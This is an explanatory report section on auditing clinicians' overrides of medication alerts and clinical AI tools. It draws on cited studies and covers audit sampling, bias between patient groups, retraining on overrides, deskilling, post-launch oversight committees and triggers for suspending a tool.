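The best-known figures on overrides come from medication alerts, most of which follow fixed rules. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In the studies that assessed appropriateness, between 29.4% and 100% of overrides were judged appropriate. For drug-interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%. In all five studies that examined adverse drug effects, inappropriate overrides were associated with an increase in those effects.

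Four studies help explain why the rate gives so little information. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, checked alerts against patients' records at an emergency department in Seoul. *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* concerns drugs that can harm the kidneys, and Slight and colleagues studied drug interactions. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* is a 2026 trial of a language model that raised a red alert when it rated a clinician's documentation as incorrect or harmful.

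| Study | Alerts | Not followed in full | Judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 382 | 92.9% | 92.4% of responses |
| Generative AI in primary care | 1,000 | 80.5% | 28.4% of decisions |
| Kidney-related drug alerts | 4,120 | 78.2% | 29.4% of 289 overrides |
| Slight and colleagues | 24,849 | 60% | 68.2% of 496 overrides |

The physicians in Seoul overrode nearly every alert and were usually right, because only 7.3% of the alerts were relevant to the patient. Park and colleagues chose these 20 alerts because physicians often overrode them, so the system's other alerts were probably better.

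In the primary care trial, a panel rated 91.8% of the AI's outputs as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% of them in full. The panel faulted the clinicians in 716 of the 1,000 encounters. Even if those included all 195 in which clinicians followed the advice in full, the panel would still have faulted them in 521 of the other 805, or 65%. Both groups of clinicians departed from at least 80% of alerts, but the first group needed fewer alerts, while the second needed to take them more seriously.

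The override rate in the log can also be wrong. In Seoul, the log listed 182 of the 382 alerts as accepted because the physician had dropped the order. The patients' records showed that in at least 155 of those cases the physician in fact overrode the alert, typically by prescribing the same thing again within 48 hours. Even when a clinician does accept an alert, the patient's care may not change. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports that clinicians accepted 56.55% of the alerts from a machine-learning system, but some of them did so by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, which may be a useful correction but doesn't change the drug the patient gets.

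### Auditing both decisions

Suppose a tool makes 2,000 recommendations in ten weeks and staff override 200 of them. Reviewers examine all 200 overrides and a random sample of 200 from the 1,800 recommendations staff accepted.

| Staff decision | Cases | Reviewed | Unjustified among those reviewed | Estimated unjustified in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overridden | 200 | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Accepted | 1,800 | 200 | 10 | About 90 |
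| Total | 2,000 | 400 | 90 | About 170 |

The sample is small, so the number of unjustified acceptances could plausibly be from 50 to 160. They are probably about half of the errors, and an audit of overrides alone would miss all of them.

It would also encourage the wrong remedy. Reviewers faulted 40% of the overrides and only 5% of the acceptances, so a manager might reasonably want staff to override less. Suppose staff then override 100 recommendations instead of 200, with the same mix of good and bad reasons. The hospital avoids 40 unjustified overrides but loses 60 justified ones. If following the AI would have been wrong in all 60 of those cases, total errors rise from 170 to 190.

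Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when real errors are rare. If a reviewer wrongly faulted 3% of the sound acceptances in the sample, about six of the ten findings would be false. A second reviewer should therefore judge every acceptance the first one faulted, mixed with some the first one passed, without knowing which are which. Neither reviewer should know the patient's outcome. Ideally, both would see the record as it stood at the time and say what they would have done before learning what the staff did.

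Poly and colleagues report excellent agreement between reviewers, with kappa values of 0.79 to 0.97, where 0 means reviewers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. Park and colleagues' reviewers reached only 0.28 when judging physicians' responses. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every case gets the same verdict, as happened in their Seoul study, so 0.28 may understate how often the reviewers agreed. A hospital should still measure agreement on its first 50 cases and clarify its criteria before reviewing the rest.

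### Comparing units and groups of patients

The next table divides the same 2,000 recommendations in two ways, first by unit and then by whether the patient needs an interpreter.

| | Recommendations | Overridden | Unjustified overrides | Acceptances sampled | Unjustified in sample | Estimated unjustified acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency department | 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 30 | 104 | 8 | 72 |
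| Medical wards | 1,000 | 140 (14%) | 50 | 96 | 2 | 18 |
| Interpreter needed | 200 | 40 (20%) | 24 | 18 | 1 | 9 |
| No interpreter needed | 1,800 | 160 (9%) | 56 | 182 | 9 | 81 |

The emergency department has an estimated 102 errors in all, compared with 68 on the wards, even though it overrides less than half as often and so looks more disciplined. Its staff seem to make more errors because they accept more bad recommendations. That estimate depends on eight findings in one unit and two in the other, a difference that could be due to chance. The hospital should review another sample before drawing conclusions about either unit.

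The difference between the patient groups is harder to dismiss. Staff override twice as often when a patient needs an interpreter, and 60% of those overrides are unjustified, compared with 35% for other patients. This may be because no interpreter was available at night or because staff took these patients' symptoms less seriously. Reviewers can't tell which from the records, so someone has to ask the staff and the patients. With only 18 acceptances sampled for this group, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1% to 26%, so reviewers should examine all 160.

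Comparing override rates between specialties can easily mislead. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 4% of the warnings in emergency care and 52% in family and internal medicine. They also overrode 60% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a drug before and 4% when the patient had not. If doctors in family and internal medicine mostly see patients who have taken these painkillers before, much of the gap between specialties may come from differences in their patients.

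The same data can't show whether clinicians treated racial groups fairly. White patients accounted for 2,302 of the warnings and Black patients for two. The study found no statistically significant difference by race, but it was unlikely to detect one with only two warnings for Black patients.

Comparing individual clinicians is usually a mistake. In the study of kidney-related alerts, 93% of prescribers triggered 20 or fewer in three years, which is too few to judge anyone. The 25 most frequent overriders rejected 95% of their alerts, yet reviewers found their overrides only slightly less appropriate than other prescribers'. Disciplining them would punish people whose judgment was about the same as their colleagues'.

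### Learning from overrides

A hospital or supplier could also use the overrides to retrain the tool. Singh, Gupta and colleagues made the most detailed proposal for this in *Learning from Disagreement* (April 2026), based on their experience at a company called Altitude. They treat a clinician's decision to reject a recommendation and do something else as a vote that the clinician's action was better. Developers already train chatbots on similar votes from people who compare two answers. Singh and colleagues argue that overrides are more informative because the voter is an expert and the hospital can later see what happened to the patient.

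They divide overrides into five types, each of which calls for a different change.

| Source of the disagreement | Example | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The patient isn't taking a medicine, and the chart doesn't show it | The data the tool receives |
| Clinical judgment | An experienced physician rejects a drug because of the patient's potassium level | The recommendation |
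| Workflow | The clinician has no time to discuss the drug at this visit | Nothing in the tool |
| Local rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | The tool's information about the clinic |
| Limited skill or confidence | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | The support the clinician gets |

The last type is the reason for their mathematics. Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians reject a good heart failure drug because they have never prescribed it, and the other 15 accept it. A system that counted votes equally would learn to stop recommending the drug. Singh and colleagues therefore give each clinician a skill score, κ, between 0 and 1, and model the chance that the clinician prefers action a to recommendation r as:

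P(a preferred to r) = σ(β × [value of a − value of r]), where β = β₀ + β₁κ

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β₀ and β₁ are positive constants. A higher κ makes β larger, so a skilled clinician's choice has more influence on what the system learns. In a simple weighted vote, the 15 would outweigh the 35 only if each of the 15 counted more than 2.3 times as much as each of the 35.

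But giving the 15 extra weight also reinforces any bad habit they share, as Singh and colleagues acknowledge. Another problem is that the system estimates the skill score partly from how well its current model predicts a clinician's choices, so a clinician who is right about something the model hasn't learned can look unskilled. A nurse who kept correctly rejecting sepsis alerts for patients with leukemia might get a low score, and the system would then give less weight to the overrides that revealed its fault.

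Singh and colleagues would catch such errors by checking the trained model against patients' outcomes. This is sensible, but they admit that it needs careful statistics, because a patient may deteriorate for reasons unrelated to the override. They also point out that if the tool wrongly stops making a recommendation, the error could go unnoticed, because clinicians can no longer accept or override the recommendation and the log contains no evidence of the mistake. They have not yet published a test of their predictions.

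Overrides can contain clinicians' mistakes. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images and then saw an AI's opinion. Their final diagnoses were correct in 95.9% of the cases where they changed their minds and accepted the AI's opinion, but in only 33 of the 104 cases where they rejected it. A system trained on those rejections would have learned a wrong answer in 71 cases.

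Giving more weight to senior clinicians would have helped only a little. After rejecting the AI's output, professors were right in 11 of 26 cases, senior residents in 14 of 30 and junior residents in 8 of 48. These clinicians saw only images, so overrides at the bedside may well be right more often.

In the audit example, a tool trained on all 200 overrides would learn from 80 bad decisions. For patients who need an interpreter, 24 of the 40 overrides were unjustified, so the tool could learn to recommend too little for them. If it did, staff would override it less often, and the unfairness would be harder to see. Singh and colleagues say their framework has no fairness constraint and needs one before anyone uses it at scale.

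Two other features should concern an ethics committee. In their model, the value of an action depends on the organisation's payment contract, so the tool could recommend different care for two identical patients covered by different contracts. They also propose a dashboard that shows supervisors which clinicians have skill gaps. Staff who know that each override affects how they appear on it have a reason to agree with the AI, even if the hospital has promised no reprisals.

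For now, it is safer to have people investigate overrides than to train the tool on them automatically. If nurses keep withholding fluids from dialysis patients against the tool's advice, the hospital can ask the supplier to add dialysis to the tool's inputs without retraining it on staff decisions. A supplier that does retrain the tool should use only cases that independent reviewers have judged, including cases where staff accepted the tool's advice. The governance committee should then test the new version on each patient group before staff see it.

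### When clinicians lose the skill to disagree

Overrides are useful only while clinicians can still judge a case without the tool. The best evidence that they may lose this skill comes from a study of experienced doctors at four endoscopy centres in Poland, published in 2025. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies the doctors did without AI before and after the centres introduced an AI tool that highlights polyps. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

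This was an observational study, so something else may have changed. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may have found less. The study also measured detection rather than overriding. But a doctor who misses more polyps unaided is less likely to notice one that the AI has missed.

Few hospitals could detect such a decline in their ordinary records. A unit would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a decline of this size. A more practical approach would be for clinicians to work through a set of old cases twice a year without the tool, so that the hospital could compare the results over time. Trainees' results need to be analyzed separately, because someone who has always worked with the AI has no earlier unaided score for comparison.

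Regular sessions without AI would give clinicians more practice, but patients would get somewhat worse care. In the ear study, clinicians corrected 384 wrong diagnoses after seeing the AI's opinion and changed 46 correct ones to wrong ones. Where a tool helps that much, clinicians should practise without it on recorded cases instead. With live patients, they can keep some of the skill by writing down their own opinion before seeing the AI's, as Kempt and Nagel's rule already requires.

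### Whether anyone is watching after launch

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to oversee the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". The article does not name the review, so readers can't check how the 12 studies were chosen or what counted as formal oversight.

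A study that doesn't mention oversight is weak evidence that the hospital had none. Researchers often write about a launch soon afterward, before there is much oversight to describe, and a paper about accuracy may leave out committee meetings. With only twelve studies, up to 22% of all deployments could have formal clinician oversight, even if the studies were a random sample of deployments and described them fully. The review is better evidence that hospitals will struggle to find a published example of oversight to copy.

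Other sources suggest that oversight after launch is patchy. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI after implementation in 2024, though most of those hospitals did not check continuously for declining performance. This is consistent with the review of 12 deployments, because a data team can monitor a tool without asking nurses about it. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of other reviews, concludes that oversight after launch exists but that the literature describes it incompletely.

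There are also counterexamples. UW Health's subcommittees, described earlier, keep meeting after a tool goes live. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes an organisation in Britain's National Health Service that studied disagreements between clinicians and a fracture-detection AI while staff were using it. The organisation then used what it learned to write a checklist for later AI projects.

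### Who reviews what

*From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity* warns that without organised oversight, responsibility for monitoring can spread across departments, and users' feedback may not reach the people with authority to change the system. The protocol should therefore state who is responsible for each part of the work.

| Group | What it reviews | How often | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
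| Clinical team | Overrides, sampled acceptances and patients the tool missed | Monthly | Change training and propose new wording for the protocol |
| AI governance committee | Accuracy, false alarms and override rates, by software version, unit and patient group | Monthly and after each update | Have the tool changed, restrict it or suspend it |
| Ethics committee | Patterns that raise questions of fairness or patients' values | Quarterly, or sooner if serious | Question the other two groups and recommend changes |

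In the audit example, the clinical team would judge the 40 overrides for patients who needed interpreters, and the governance committee would check whether the tool was also less accurate for them. The ethics committee would ask whether the hospital was giving these patients worse care and what the patients thought of their care, which it can do without staff names. Before the meeting ends, the three groups should assign each finding to a named person with a deadline, or they may discuss the same problem for a year.

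### Revising the protocol or suspending the tool

The group should agree before launch on what will trigger retraining, restricting or withdrawing the tool, while nobody has to defend a failing one. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a review of AI in joint replacement, recommends setting these triggers in advance. The thresholds below are examples for a drafting group to adjust.

| What the hospital finds | Response |
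|---|---|
| Staff choose "other" for more than 10% of overrides | Revise the list of grounds |
| Prescribers miss the deadline in more than 10% of cases | Change the staffing or the deadline |
| Reviewers fault most overrides on one ground | Rewrite that ground and retrain staff |
| Weekly overrides leave their usual range | Investigate within a week |
| Accuracy for one patient group falls below the agreed minimum | Stop using the tool for that group |
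| An update performs worse than the previous version | Return to the previous version |
| Recommendations appear on the wrong patients' records | Suspend the tool at once and investigate afterwards |

A simple way to set the usual range is the average plus or minus three times its square root. With 20 overrides a week, as in the audit example, that gives roughly 7 to 33. If the workload stayed steady, chance alone would rarely produce a number outside that range. A sudden rise may mean the tool has broken. A fall below seven also needs investigating, because it may mean either that the tool has improved or that staff have stopped checking it.

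Suspending the AI requires an off switch like the one Bruce describes, designed before launch. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals also specify unacceptable failures before deployment and keep the ability to restore an earlier version.

If the sepsis tool has already created fluid orders, switching off its alerts may leave those orders active, so someone has to find and cancel them. Once the on-call informatics lead has switched a tool off, only the AI governance committee should be able to turn it back on. Otherwise, a manager who wants the tool back could restore it before anyone has found the fault.

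Switching off a tool also removes its correct advice, so staff need another way to screen for sepsis while the alerts are off. Before launch, the hospital should rehearse switching the tool off and telling the wards. A night nurse who doesn't know the alerts are off may take the lack of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.
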